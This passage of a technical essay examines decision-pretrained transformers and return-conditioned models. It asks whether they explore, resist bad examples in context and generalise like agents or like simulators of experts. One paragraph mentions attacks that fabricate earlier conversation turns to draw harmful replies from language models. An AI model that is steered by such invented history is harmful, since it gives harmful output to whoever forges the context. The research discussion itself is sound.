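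This method uses the experts' behaviour as evidence about a goal and then plans in a way that accounts for what it doesn't know, which is close to what the agent view attributes to DPT. Decision pretraining already provides part of what is missing, because its contexts contain rewards. A DPT model trained on the tiger problem would have seen that listening gives a reward of −1 and what it reveals, but the training loss would still never favour listening.

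The gap also matters outside toy problems, where it is harder to isolate. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated cars on about 150,000 recordings of human driving and restricted what the cars could see. A car that sees only four metres ahead should drive more cautiously than a human, but no human in the data demonstrates how. The paper compared pure imitation with imitation plus a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. When the car saw everything within four metres, the penalty reduced the share of scenarios in which it left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%, while collisions stayed at about 24%. When the car saw only a four-metre cone, the penalty made its driving safer on average but less like the human's. In the runs inspected, cars trained with the penalty braked hard when something came into view, whereas the human drivers had anticipated it and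 braked smoothly.

These results fit the imitation gap but do not prove that the gap caused them. The penalty also improved safety when the car's view was unrestricted, and one would expect a penalty for crashes to reduce crashes even without a gap. Grislain and colleagues reply that even with an unrestricted view, the car lacks some of what a human perceives, such as the sound of traffic.

### Learning from privileged teachers since 2025

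Recent work treats the gap as a known limit on imitation and focuses on ways around it. *RAIL* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for the gap to disappear: the teacher's observation must provide no information about the teacher's action beyond what the student already sees. In decision pretraining, this holds once the context shows which action is best. The gap therefore affects the early part of a run, and how much it hurts performance depends on how long the model takes to reach that point without the exploratory actions that no expert demonstrates.

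*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) studies decisions about which patients to accept. One of its experts knows all future arrivals and almost never has to reject an urgent patient. A policy trained to imitate this expert must decide without that knowledge, and the paper concludes that this mismatch lowers the policy's performance however well it learns.

One remedy is to change the teacher. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a grid in which the teacher sees all eight neighbouring squares and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route involves no turning, but a student that does not turn walks into obstacles it cannot see. The student can learn to turn by imitation only if the teacher turns at every step, even though the teacher gains nothing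 from turning.

Other researchers have changed decision pretraining itself. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) argues that a DPT model lacks exploration because it learns only from a fixed dataset, and adds a signal based on predicting rewards. The bandit results of Lee and colleagues don't support a claim this strong, since their model explored well where trying an arm was the only way to learn about it. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) divides the work between two networks. One learns by supervised training to infer the hidden fact, and the other learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions. The second network's reward depends on how much its actions help the first, so its training directly rewards actions that reveal information.

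Language models have a similar problem in *self-distillation*, where a teacher copy of a model sees the solution to a task and a student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the solution. A teacher that has seen the solution rarely expresses doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) suggests that the student may therefore lose expressions of doubt that help it reason when it is uncertain. Like the light switch, checking an intermediate result takes effort and is useful only to someone who does not know the answer.

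Some of the remedies resemble those for the door and grid tasks. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a method that ignores the teacher's predictions wherever they differ too much from the student's, much as ADVISOR does. Another method gives the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the answer. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the teacher to earn reward while staying close to the student.

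A teacher that can see the solution does not always give better guidance. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from points where a model had made a mistake and compared continuations chosen with and without access to the solution. Seeing the solution raised the success rate from 57% to 63% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference for models with 4 and 8 billion.

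### Why Dark Room does not expose the gap

DPT nevertheless explored Dark Room, the 10 × 10 grid with a hidden goal, well. Lee and colleagues tested it online on 20 goals held out of training. DPT solved them faster on average than algorithm distillation and reached a higher final return than RL², which trains on reward. PPO, which learned each task from scratch, had made no significant progress after 40 episodes. DPT also learned more efficiently than algorithm distillation and RL² in a 3D room with four coloured boxes, one of which was the target.

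Informed experts are poor teachers of exploration, but these results are possible because even a perfect search of Dark Room requires no move that every expert would avoid. The only way to find out whether a square is the goal is to stand on it, and the expert for that goal would walk there too. A player that starts in a corner and sweeps the room row by row visits all 100 squares in 99 moves, so it finds the goal within the first episode. When it moves sideways, it does what the expert for the next square in the row would do, and when it moves up at the end of a row, it does what the experts for the higher rows would do. The 3D room is similar, because the player tests a box by going to it.

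An ideal DPT model gives every move in this sweep a positive probability, but it would rarely make all of them in order. Its exploration in Dark Room can therefore be inefficient, though it never entirely excludes a crucial kind of action.

The comparison with RL² is also less direct than it looks. Lee and colleagues trained RL² to adapt within four episodes and measured its return after those four, whereas DPT can keep adding episodes to its context. RL² used a small recurrent network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It also had to learn from a reward that an untrained agent seldom finds, while DPT received the correct action for every training example. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that sparse rewards remain difficult for agents that don't explore enough, and describes a fix that rewards only the later episodes so that the agent can use the first ones to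 explore. Where there is no imitation gap, expert labels can be easier to learn from than rewards.

Adding one action to the task would distinguish the ideal DPT model from a return-maximising agent. Suppose the player could use one step to look at a map that shows the goal. An expert who already knows where the goal is would never look, so the ideal DPT model would not either, and it would keep searching square by square. A return-maximising agent would look on its first step and then walk straight to the goal. Lee and colleagues did not include such an action, and adding one would require new training data in which some players use the map.

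### The expert's knowledge decides

The gap comes from what the expert knows, and it can disappear without any change to the training objective. Grislain and colleagues showed this in a 13 × 13 maze with imitators that learned only to predict an expert's actions. An imitator that could see only the squares around it never learned to search for the goal from an expert who always saw it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an expert with the same restricted view, and that expert searched. A network that imitated it quickly reached the highest return possible with that view.

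Weihs and colleagues more gradually varied the difference between how far the teacher and the student could see, in a grid where the goal is in one of the corners. Students did almost as well as possible when their teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. The largest differences did not always produce the worst students. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that search for objects. It trains otherwise identical students on two planners, one that knows where everything is and one that has to search room by room.

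In the example with 100 arms, an expert who wanted the highest return but did not know the paying arm would take the revealing action first. A network trained to predict her actions would do the same, just as the network that Duan and colleagues trained on the Gittins method copied that method's exploration. The network has to learn from an expert who values information, and not every uninformed expert does. A Thompson sampler also lacks information about which arm pays, but it never takes the revealing action, and neither would a network trained to imitate it.

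We need to know what a network was trained on before we can tell whether an exploratory action suggests a simulator or an agent. In a language model's training data, many writers look things up, ask questions and run tests because they don't know the answer. A model that asks a user for a missing detail may be predicting what such a writer would do. The same behaviour would be much harder to explain on the simulator view if the model had been trained only on experts who already knew the answer.

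Even then, a few revealing actions would prove little. The ideal predictor gives these actions a probability of exactly zero, but a trained network only approximates that predictor. A network that gives the revealing action a probability of 0.0001 by mistake has about a 5% chance of taking it at least once in 500 rounds. *Vintix II* checked that its model's choices become more certain as evidence accumulates, using contexts of up to 500 transitions, but this check is not enough either because it does not cover actions that are never optimal.

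A better test would vary how useful the information is. Researchers could train DPT on runs of different lengths with labels from informed experts, tell the model how many rounds remain, and compare the probabilities it gives to two equally unrewarding actions, only one of which reveals information. If the revealing action gets probability only through error, its probability should be about as small as the other action's and should not depend on how many rounds remain. If its probability rises with more rounds left, the model is responding to the information's later usefulness, even though the experts never chose an action for that reason.

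## How poor play, demonstrations and target returns in the prompt change behaviour

Alignment researchers proposed the poor-play test for language models in 2023. It fills the prompt with examples of the model acting badly. An agent should still act well, because its earlier failures do not change its goal, whereas a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad actor and keep acting badly.

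### Poor play in Dark Room

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on DPT, but to find out whether the model could learn from poor data. They gave it fixed contexts from 20 Dark Room goals held out of training. When the contexts came from players who moved at random and earned 1.1 on average, DPT earned 61.5. If a context contained a step onto the goal, the model went straight to it.

DPT seems to pass the test as an agent would, but the simulator view predicts the same result. In training, the play in the context was often poor, but the label was always the expert's optimal action. An ideal predictor would therefore not expect a bad label after a bad context. It would treat the poor play as evidence about where the goal is, not about the expert's skill.

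A score of 61.5 is still well below the roughly 91 an expert earns by walking straight to the goal, and DPT came close to the optimum when experts had filled the contexts. Many of the random players probably never reached the goal, so their contexts did not show where it was. This is a more likely explanation for the lower score than bad examples making the model play worse. A cleaner test would compare contexts that contain the same information about the task but come from players of different skill.

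Algorithm distillation (AD) did well with expert contexts but worse than DPT with random ones. Lee and colleagues explain that AD learns to infer a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one. In AD's training data, poor play is followed by better but often still mediocre play. A predictor trained on such data should respond to random play by predicting the actions of a learner who has made some progress. Poor play in the prompt should therefore lower its performance, as the test predicts.

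AD and DPT both learned only by prediction, but DPT passes the test and AD does worse. This is probably because AD learned to predict actors of varying skill, while DPT learned to predict only good ones. Passing is therefore weak evidence of agency in a model that has only predicted good actors. Failing is stronger evidence against agency, because a competent return-maximising agent has no reason to play badly just because somebody else did.

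The test would separate the two views if researchers trained DPT on experts of different skill. Suppose 99% of the experts are careful and pull the best of five arms 90% of the time, while the other 1% are careless and pull it 20% of the time. The context shows clearly which arm is best, and the input also contains a few earlier pulls by the expert whose next pull the model must predict. Each bad pull is eight times as likely from a careless expert as from a careful one. An ideal predictor would then behave as follows.

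| Bad pulls by the expert in the input | Probability that the expert is careless | Probability that the model pulls the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.20 |

A return-maximising agent would pull the best arm every time, whatever the expert had done. The predictor plays almost the same after one mistake but no better than chance after five, even though it has all the information it needs to play well.

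### When a popular action counts as advice

A context can also contain good play. Suppose a player has pulled arm 3 of a five-armed bandit 500 times, with an average payout of 0.6, and has never pulled the others. If the player knew which arm was best, the model should choose arm 3 too. But standard DPT learned from compliant contexts, in which how often an arm is pulled is not evidence of its payout.

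An ideal DPT model therefore uses only the payouts. The probability that all four untried arms pay less than 0.6 is $0.6^4$, or 0.13, so arm 3 has a 0.13 chance of being the best and each of the others has 0.22. Offline, where the model takes the most probable action, it switches from arm 3 to an untried arm. It does this whenever the demonstrated arm pays less than about 0.67. In about 13% of these bandits, even the best arm pays less than that, so the model would switch away from the best arm after seeing it demonstrated.

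Lee and colleagues compared standard DPT with DPT-Exp, which they trained on contexts that favoured the best arm. They tested both on new contexts ranging from entirely random to entirely optimal pulls. Standard DPT continued to perform like Thompson sampling. DPT-Exp performed like the lower-confidence-bound rule, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each arm's average reward. It did better than standard DPT when the contexts contained many optimal pulls.

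The penalty shrinks as an arm gets more pulls, so the rule also tends to favour popular arms. For example, if one arm averaged 0.6 over 400 pulls and another averaged 0.8 over four pulls, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.5 and the rule picks the first arm. DPT-Exp may resemble the rule because it learned that popular arms tend to be good, so the resemblance does not show that it learned to be cautious.

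An ideal predictor of this kind would not follow every demonstration either. Suppose half the contexts with a single popular arm come from experts and half from players who chose their arm at random. If the popular arm averages 0.6, its chance of being the best rises from 0.13 to 0.47, and the model should stay with it. If it averages 0.2, that chance is just under 0.01, because an expert would rarely face a bandit whose best arm gives so little reward.

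A return-maximising agent that knew how the contexts were produced would draw the same conclusions, so following good demonstrations does not distinguish the two views. Demonstrations of some other aim or restriction would be more useful. In the 2023 discussion of the poor-play test, one researcher imagined a model that makes programs run faster, where small local edits are safe but sweeping ones may break something. A predictor given demonstrations of small edits should keep making them, whereas an agent trained to pursue speed would have a reason to make larger ones. Nobody can run this test on standard DPT, because all its experts pursue reward without restriction.

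Language models sometimes favour actions that appear often in their context, even when those actions earn low rewards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandits with ten arms. The version with 2 billion parameters became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the context, even if its reward was low. The version with 27 billion chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, but it was too greedy and usually took the arm with the best rewards so far. The small model may just have been repeating its context rather than treating frequent actions as advice, since an ideal predictor would also have considered the rewards.

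### Asking for a high return

The prompt of a Decision Transformer contains a target return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a model learns from unlimited data. If the players in the logs choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\beta(a \mid s)$, then a model with target $g$ chooses it with probability

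$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

The fraction is above 1 if returns of $g$ are more common after this action than overall. The model therefore shifts the logged behaviour towards actions after which the target return was more common.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only the gamble ever earns 3 in the logs, so a model prompted with a target return of 3 always gambles and earns 0.3 on average. A DPT model would learn to take the safe action, because it is trained to predict the choices of an optimal expert, who maximizes average reward.

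One might object that an agent instructed to earn exactly 3 would also gamble, since nothing else can pay that much. An example in *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) avoids this objection. One action always pays 1, and two others are gambles. The logged players chose each of the three a third of the time. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among players who ended with exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A model with a target of 1 copies these proportions and averages

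$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

An agent that wanted a return of 1 would always take the safe action, which guarantees exactly that. The model gambles a third of the time, even with unlimited training data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model pursues its target, but it is what we would expect if the model predicts the actions of players who happened to earn 1.

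Changing the target return can help, but not always. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with numbers added here, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1. The player in the logs took the good action only 10% of the time, so the two actions produced equally many returns of 1 (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). With a target of 1, the model therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return that occurs is 0, and with that target the model almost always chooses the bad action.

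Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose that each action has its usual result except with probability $\epsilon$, that the logged players reach the target with probability at least $\alpha$, and that the target falls by each reward received. For episodes of $H$ steps, the expected return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

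If each action always has the same result, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the model reaches its target, so it plays optimally when the target is the highest possible return. This fits the graph experiment of Chen and colleagues, where moves involve no luck and a model trained on random walks found shortest paths.

However, the logs must contain enough examples of the target return. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, only the logged player's choices are random. One route gives a reward of 1 for each correct action, but she acts correctly there only 10% of the time. On the other route she acts correctly half the time, for a reward of 0.5 per correct action. A total reward of 5 is then about 98 times as likely to have come from the worse route. Only totals above half the number of steps indicate the better route, and in a 20-step episode she reaches such a total less than once in ten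 billion attempts.

Paster and colleagues remove luck from the target. They prove that a model can reliably achieve a result only if knowing the result in advance would not help predict how the environment responds to the player's actions. Their method, ESPER, uses a network to sort the logged episodes into groups. It trains this network so that an episode's group helps predict how the player acted but does not help a second network predict the environment's random responses. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the model on those averages. In the first example, gambles would form a group with an average of 0.3, so a model given a target of 1 would choose the safe action.

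Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The highest expected score on each task is 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random element in the opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

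ESPER was best or tied for best on all three, although each figure averages only three training runs. The model still learns by predicting logged actions, and ESPER changes only what the target represents, so the improvement does not require a model that plans.

Researchers still use return conditioning. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula for several returns at once, which lets a user set a separate target for each objective.

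### Three players in one small network

In a small enough task, we can see directly which behaviour a target return selects. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes a single-layer network that plays on a grid with moving obstacles. The reward for reaching a green square is at most 1 and is lower for slower players. Walking into a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The training episodes came from a PPO learner at different stages of its training, so they include both failures and successes. The network receives only its current view and the target return.

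With a target of 0.9, the network avoids walls and obstacles and enters the green square. With a target of 0, it avoids all three and usually survives until time runs out. With a target of −1, it still avoids walls and the green square but walks into obstacles. The same weights produce all three behaviours, so the network cannot be described as having a general preference for high returns.

A defender of the agent view could say that the network's one goal is to hit its target. The results at a target of −1 count slightly against this, because walking into a wall would also earn −1 and the network does not seem to do it. A predictor would avoid walls if the failed players in the logs had mostly hit obstacles. But the avoidance could also come from the input format, which represents types of object by numbers. One of the numbers for walls is especially large, and this seems to have made the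 network avoid walls strongly whatever its target. The analysis presents its findings as a proof of concept.

For targets between these three, the network's return did not follow the target closely. This is weak evidence for or against either view, because no training episode had a return between −1 and 0, and earning exactly 0.5, for example, would require reaching the green square at a particular time while obstacles moved at random.

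A follow-up experiment used a larger Decision Transformer trained on a mixture of players. The task was to look at an object, walk down a corridor and turn towards a matching object. A third of the training episodes came from a competent player, and the rest from the same player making much more random choices. The model walked to the matching object when given a high target return and to the wrong one when given a target of 0. When a person took over the controls and left the usual route, the model seemed to start predicting the more random player. This observation was informal, but it is the expected result of the poor-play test for a predictor trained on players of different skill.

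### Language models after bad examples

Language models learn from a far wider mixture of actors. The closest test of poor play for them is Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, in which errors in a model's earlier answers made its later answers less accurate. Each turn introduced a new word to look up, so a model could not succeed or fail just by copying an earlier answer. The prompt also contained correct worked examples. The effect appeared even in three models with over 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were almost always right at turn 100 when their history contained no errors.

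Conversation length cannot explain this, because it was the same in both conditions. The models could also clearly do the sums. The pattern matches the earlier table, in which a predictor assigns more probability to the expert being careless as bad pulls accumulate.

A single error seems to have a different effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* had the small model Qwen3-8B number a long series of records and, at around the hundredth record, added 10 to one number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number but kept adding 1 correctly, which is reasonable for a predictor that has seen about a hundred correct lines and one mistake. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

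Nam and colleagues found that models became less accurate after wrong answers were inserted into conversations, but this is weaker evidence on whether a model infers a bad actor, because most of the errors seem to be copies. They gave seven small models difficult four-option science questions after ten turns with the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 75% and 99% of its wrong answers repeated the one in the conversation. If the bad examples had only made the models careless, about a third would have matched, since each question has three wrong options. A predictor might still copy the answer without inferring a bad actor, because someone who has given the same answer ten times will probably give it again, whether or not she is competent.

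Language models also tend to stay consistent with opinions expressed earlier in a conversation. Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims. With no earlier statement in the conversation, fewer than 5% of answers went against the model's usual position. This rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite position, and to 28% when the conversation falsely showed the model itself supporting it. A reader of that transcript would expect the same speaker to stand by its earlier statements.

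Good examples also had a strong effect. After five turns that repeated one correct program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only one program across all 50 attempts at each of three of the five coding problems. Without the example, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for them. So a drop in performance after bad examples may come from a general tendency to continue whatever is in the prompt, and testing only bad examples cannot show whether it does.

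Similar signs appear in longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues read through language models' failed attempts at three benchmarks, looking for models that kept building on their earlier mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% in WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. They caution that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. A model may also repeat itself just because it can't solve the task, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

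Attackers can exploit this influence of the context. Nam and colleagues cite attacks in which the attacker invents the earlier turns of a conversation to get harmful replies. A predictor that inferred a harmful character from those turns would be vulnerable, but so would a model that just follows the format of its context.

### Why reasoning models resist

In the running-total experiment, Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were as accurate after a history of only errors as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models away from continuing the text and towards getting the task right, which would support the agent view. Alternatively, the models may treat each turn separately because the history does not include their earlier reasoning. Their new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so the errors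 may have had little chance to influence it.

Other results from the same paper are consistent with the second explanation. When the researchers showed an ordinary model only the most recent turns, its earlier errors did less harm, even without further training. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not protect them if the errors remained in the context. Telling them to check their earlier totals helped some of them at first, but the checking used up the available context and the models later failed more sharply. These results don't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning, but they show that a model can resist bad examples without having acquired a goal.

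The mixture of actors explains the contrast with DPT more directly. To predict ordinary text well, a model should continue a run of mistakes or a stated opinion, but to predict DPT's labels well, it should not continue bad play. If this explanation is right, training language models on conversations in which good answers follow bad ones should also make them resist bad examples.

Nam and colleagues' training with artificial mistakes comes close to testing this. They added the mistakes to direct preference optimisation as well as to the reinforcement learning described earlier. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one, and does not require it to act for reward. With the mistakes added, accuracy following bad examples was 34 to 35% higher than with standard direct preference optimisation. The gain was smaller than with reinforcement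 learning, but under both methods, training on good answers that followed bad contexts improved accuracy. The gains did not reliably carry over to conversations in which the models made the mistakes themselves. Nam and colleagues point out that a model may fail there because it cannot solve the problem at all.

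## Behaviour on tasks unlike the training tasks

Researchers usually test DPT on new tasks, but most of these resemble the training tasks. In Lee and colleagues' standard bandits, a new machine has average payouts that no training machine had, but they come from the same range, so the prior covers them. A harder test uses a task that the training distribution could not produce.

### Tasks with zero prior probability

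Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that task, so a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, however strong the evidence. An exact posterior sampler therefore never picks such a task to act on.

Suppose all the training goals in Dark Room lay in the right half, and the true goal is in the third column from the left. The player starts in the bottom left corner. An exact sampler draws a goal on the right and follows its expert, who walks up to that goal's row and then right. In the first episode, there is a one in ten chance that the true goal lies in the same row. If it does, the player crosses the true goal, collects a reward of 1 and walks on to an empty square, although staying on the goal would have earned about 90.

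After that episode, the evidence contradicts every training task, since none has a reward on the left. The posterior weights are all zero, so they cannot be scaled to sum to 1. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because it assumes that the training data covers every input the network may receive. What the network does next depends on how it generalises.

If rewards are noisy, the data never completely rule out any training task, and the posterior concentrates on the training tasks that fit best. Suppose that in every training bandit, one of the first four arms wins 90% of the time and the others win 10% of the time. In the test bandit, arm 5 wins 90% of the time and the others win 10% of the time. An ideal DPT model never pulls arm 5, so its expected regret over 500 pulls is 400.

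The agent view predicts that the model would keep looking for reward, but only on the assumption that its beliefs are broader than its training tasks, or that it could broaden them after the first four arms all gave poor rewards. Otherwise, a return-maximising agent with the same prior would also be certain that arm 5 is bad, and would never pull it.

### The mismatch factor

The regret bound for MDPs contains a factor $\mathcal{C}$ for differences between training and test tasks. It is at least as large as the highest ratio of a task's test probability to its training probability:

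$$\mathcal{C} \;\geq\; \sup_\tau \frac{p_{\text{test}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{train}}(\tau)}.$$

Lee and colleagues derive the factor in one step. The test average gives each task at most $\mathcal{C}$ times the weight it has in the training average. Regret is never negative, so

$$\sum_\tau p_{\text{test}}(\tau)\,\text{Reg}_\tau \;\leq\; \mathcal{C} \sum_\tau p_{\text{train}}(\tau)\,\text{Reg}_\tau.$$

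Suppose the test goals in Dark Room are spread evenly over the left half, so each of its 50 squares has a test probability of 0.02. The factor $\mathcal{C}$ then depends on how often the training goals fell in that half. The player needs $\mathcal{C}^2$ times as many episodes for the same guarantee, because the bound on average regret per episode shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

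| Training goals in the left half | Smallest possible $\mathcal{C}$ | Episodes for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 times as many |
| 10% | 10 | 100 times as many |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 times as many |
| None | Infinite | No number is enough |

Actual behaviour can be much better than the bound. If 1% of the training goals lay on the left, an exact sampler would search mostly on the right at first. But each failed episode there rules out at least one square, so it would search only on the left after at most 50 such episodes.

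The factor also does not depend on how similar two tasks are. It is infinite both for a goal one square outside the training region and for a completely different game. The bound therefore cannot explain any success on tasks that could not have appeared in training.

### New noise, new goals and new controls

In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained their bandit model on rewards whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, then tested it at other noise levels. It was about as robust as Thompson sampling. The model still performed well, both offline and online, when they replaced the continuous rewards with rewards of 0 or 1.

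These bandits had zero prior probability, but an exact posterior over the training tasks would still work for them. With normally distributed noise of a known size, this posterior depends only on how often the player pulled each arm and on the arm's average reward. These averages approach the true means even if the noise has another size or shape, so the training task that fits best has the same best arm as the real task. The posterior is only too narrow or too wide. For example, the rewards of an arm that wins half the time have a standard deviation of 0.5, not the 0.3 of the training tasks, while for an arm that wins 90% of the time it is exactly 0.3. A zero prior is harmful when the training tasks that best fit the evidence require actions that are wrong for the real task.

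The held-out goals in Dark Room are more informative, because a context that shows a reward on one of these 20 squares rules out all 80 training tasks and leaves the exact posterior undefined. DPT still did about as well on these goals as on the training goals.

DPT also had to stay on the held-out goal squares, although no training example had "stay" as its label there, because an expert stays put only on her own goal. A player that could not stay would have to keep stepping off the goal and back, and would get about half the possible reward, except where it could stand still by walking into a wall. With expert demonstrations in its context, DPT came close to the optimum, so it had apparently learned to stay wherever the reward was.

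The researchers chose the held-out squares at random, so a held-out square away from the walls had a 99.9% chance of having a training goal in at least one of its four neighbouring squares. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can fill gaps in a familiar region, which is easier than searching a half of the room that contained no training goals.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues fixed the goal in a corner and shuffled the five controls, so that the action for "up" might move the player left. They tested DPT on 20 arrangements held out from training. Given 100 steps of recorded play, it found the optimal policy every time, with a return of 83. Online, once it had identified the arrangement, it became nearly optimal within one episode.

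Any two arrangements differ in at least two controls, so a record that shows what every control does in a new arrangement rules out all the training tasks, and the exact posterior is again undefined. But a network can succeed by inferring each control separately, because its training included other arrangements in which the "up" action moved the player left.

The last of these tests used a Dark Room with three possible tasks. The training data contained only expert demonstrations of two of them. The context at test time also contained only demonstrations of those two, yet the model found a path that solved the third by joining parts of both routes. But Lee and colleagues show only one path, report no success rate and do not explain how the model could tell where the third goal was. A model might also produce such a path by following one expert for a few steps and then the other, without inferring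 anything about the third task.

### Regularities and goals

The results on held-out goals and shuffled controls are evidence against the claim that DPT computes an exact posterior over its training tasks. They suggest that it learned regularities shared by those tasks, such as that the goal is where the reward appeared and that a control has the same effect everywhere in the room.

A defender of the simulator view can accept this. If the network's implicit prior covers all 100 squares, the network can predict what an expert would do with a goal that no training expert had. Predictions from the simulator view are then less precise, because researchers can no longer calculate the prior from the training distribution.

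These results also do not show that the model has a goal of its own. The same regularities would help a network trained to avoid the rewarded square, as with labels for the worst arm.

A more revealing test would be one where following a pattern learned in training leads away from reward. In Dark Room, the goal never moves during a task. A test could move the goal to another square after the player had spent ten steps on it. A network that has only learned to go where the reward appeared would stay on the old square or keep returning to it, whereas a system that seeks reward more flexibly would start searching again. Lee and colleagues did not run a test of this kind.

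### How the variety of training tasks matters

A network that memorises which tasks occur in training can predict slightly better than one that learns only the general rule. Suppose it had to name the goal square in Dark Room before seeing any evidence. If $N$ of the 100 squares are training goals, memorising them lowers the loss by

$$\ln\frac{100}{N},$$

which is 2.30 for 10 goals and 0.22 for 80. The gain is smaller for DPT, which predicts moves and not goals, but it also shrinks as more squares are used. Meanwhile, the list to be memorised gets longer. More variety in training should therefore favour the general rule.

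The arrangement of the training goals matters as well as their number. If the goals fill the right half, the network can gain 0.69 by learning only that goals are on the right. If 20 scattered squares are left out instead, it would have to memorize all 20 for a gain of 0.22. DPT's success on scattered squares is therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it were trained on the right half and the true goal were in the left half.

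This argument is an inference from the loss, and the 2023 experiments do not test it directly. Performance fell when Lee and colleagues cut the Dark Room training data to 10,000 examples, a tenth of the original size, but fewer examples are not necessarily less varied. Their experiment in a 3D room with four boxes included all four tasks in training, so it provides no evidence about new tasks. They suggest that more diverse training tasks could significantly improve generalisation.

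A broad training distribution can also help when the type of problem isn't known in advance. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to set prices and stock levels on tasks where demand was a linear function of market conditions in half the cases and quadratic in the other half. The transformer did better than algorithms built for linear demand, most clearly when demand was quadratic in some or all of the test tasks. Those algorithms in effect gave quadratic demand a prior probability of zero, whereas the transformer was trained on both types.

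Wang and colleagues trained a pricing model with a noise variance of 0.2 and tested it at 0.1 and 0.3. It had lower regret than the comparison algorithms at every noise level. This is a mild test because, as with the noisy bandits, the noise level doesn't affect the best price.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar histories

Even in a familiar task, a deployed model can produce histories that were rare in training. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it later predicts from. Training minimises the loss on histories generated by a fixed rule, but performance in deployment depends on the loss on the model's own histories.

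Their remedy, described earlier, is to let the partly trained model generate some of its training histories. If a share $\kappa$ still comes from the fixed rule, their bound on the deployment loss contains a penalty proportional to

$$T\left[\kappa\, W(\text{rule}, \text{final model}) + (1-\kappa)\, W(\text{earlier model}, \text{final model})\right].$$

Here $T$ is the length of a run and $W$ measures how far apart two distributions of histories are. An earlier version of the model usually plays more like the final one than the fixed rule does, so a smaller $\kappa$ should reduce the penalty, but generating histories with the model takes longer.

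Wang and colleagues compared two training runs of 130 rounds. One began to use the model's own histories after round 50, and from then on it had lower regret on new tasks than the other. The same happened in linear bandits, in stock management and with DPT's own architecture on bandits with 20 arms. The method worked about equally well when 10%, 33% or 66% of the new histories came from the fixed rule, but less well at 90%. The choice of fixed rule (UCB, the researchers' own rule or a mixture of the two) made little difference to the final result.

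The two runs differed only in their histories, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model has a goal. The standard model may play poorly only because it has reached histories that its training covered poorly.

### Noisier bandits and false rewards

*In-Context Curiosity* tested DPT on three-armed bandits with more noise than in training. In one training set, the reward variance was always 0.1, and the policy that generated the contexts pulled the best arm 80% of the time and otherwise chose an arm at random. DPT's regret increased quickly as the test variance rose through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

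The paper's remedy adds a second network that estimates each arm's average reward. The training loss includes a bonus for putting probability on arms whose rewards the second network estimates badly. Across 1,000 test bandits at each noise level, regret rose more slowly with noise than under standard DPT. The advantage was smaller after training on more varied data, with variances from 0.1 to 1 and only 20% of pulls deliberately choosing the best arm, and it faded as the test noise grew further. The paper presents the method as a way to reduce the bias from limited data, not as a replacement for modelling the posterior properly.

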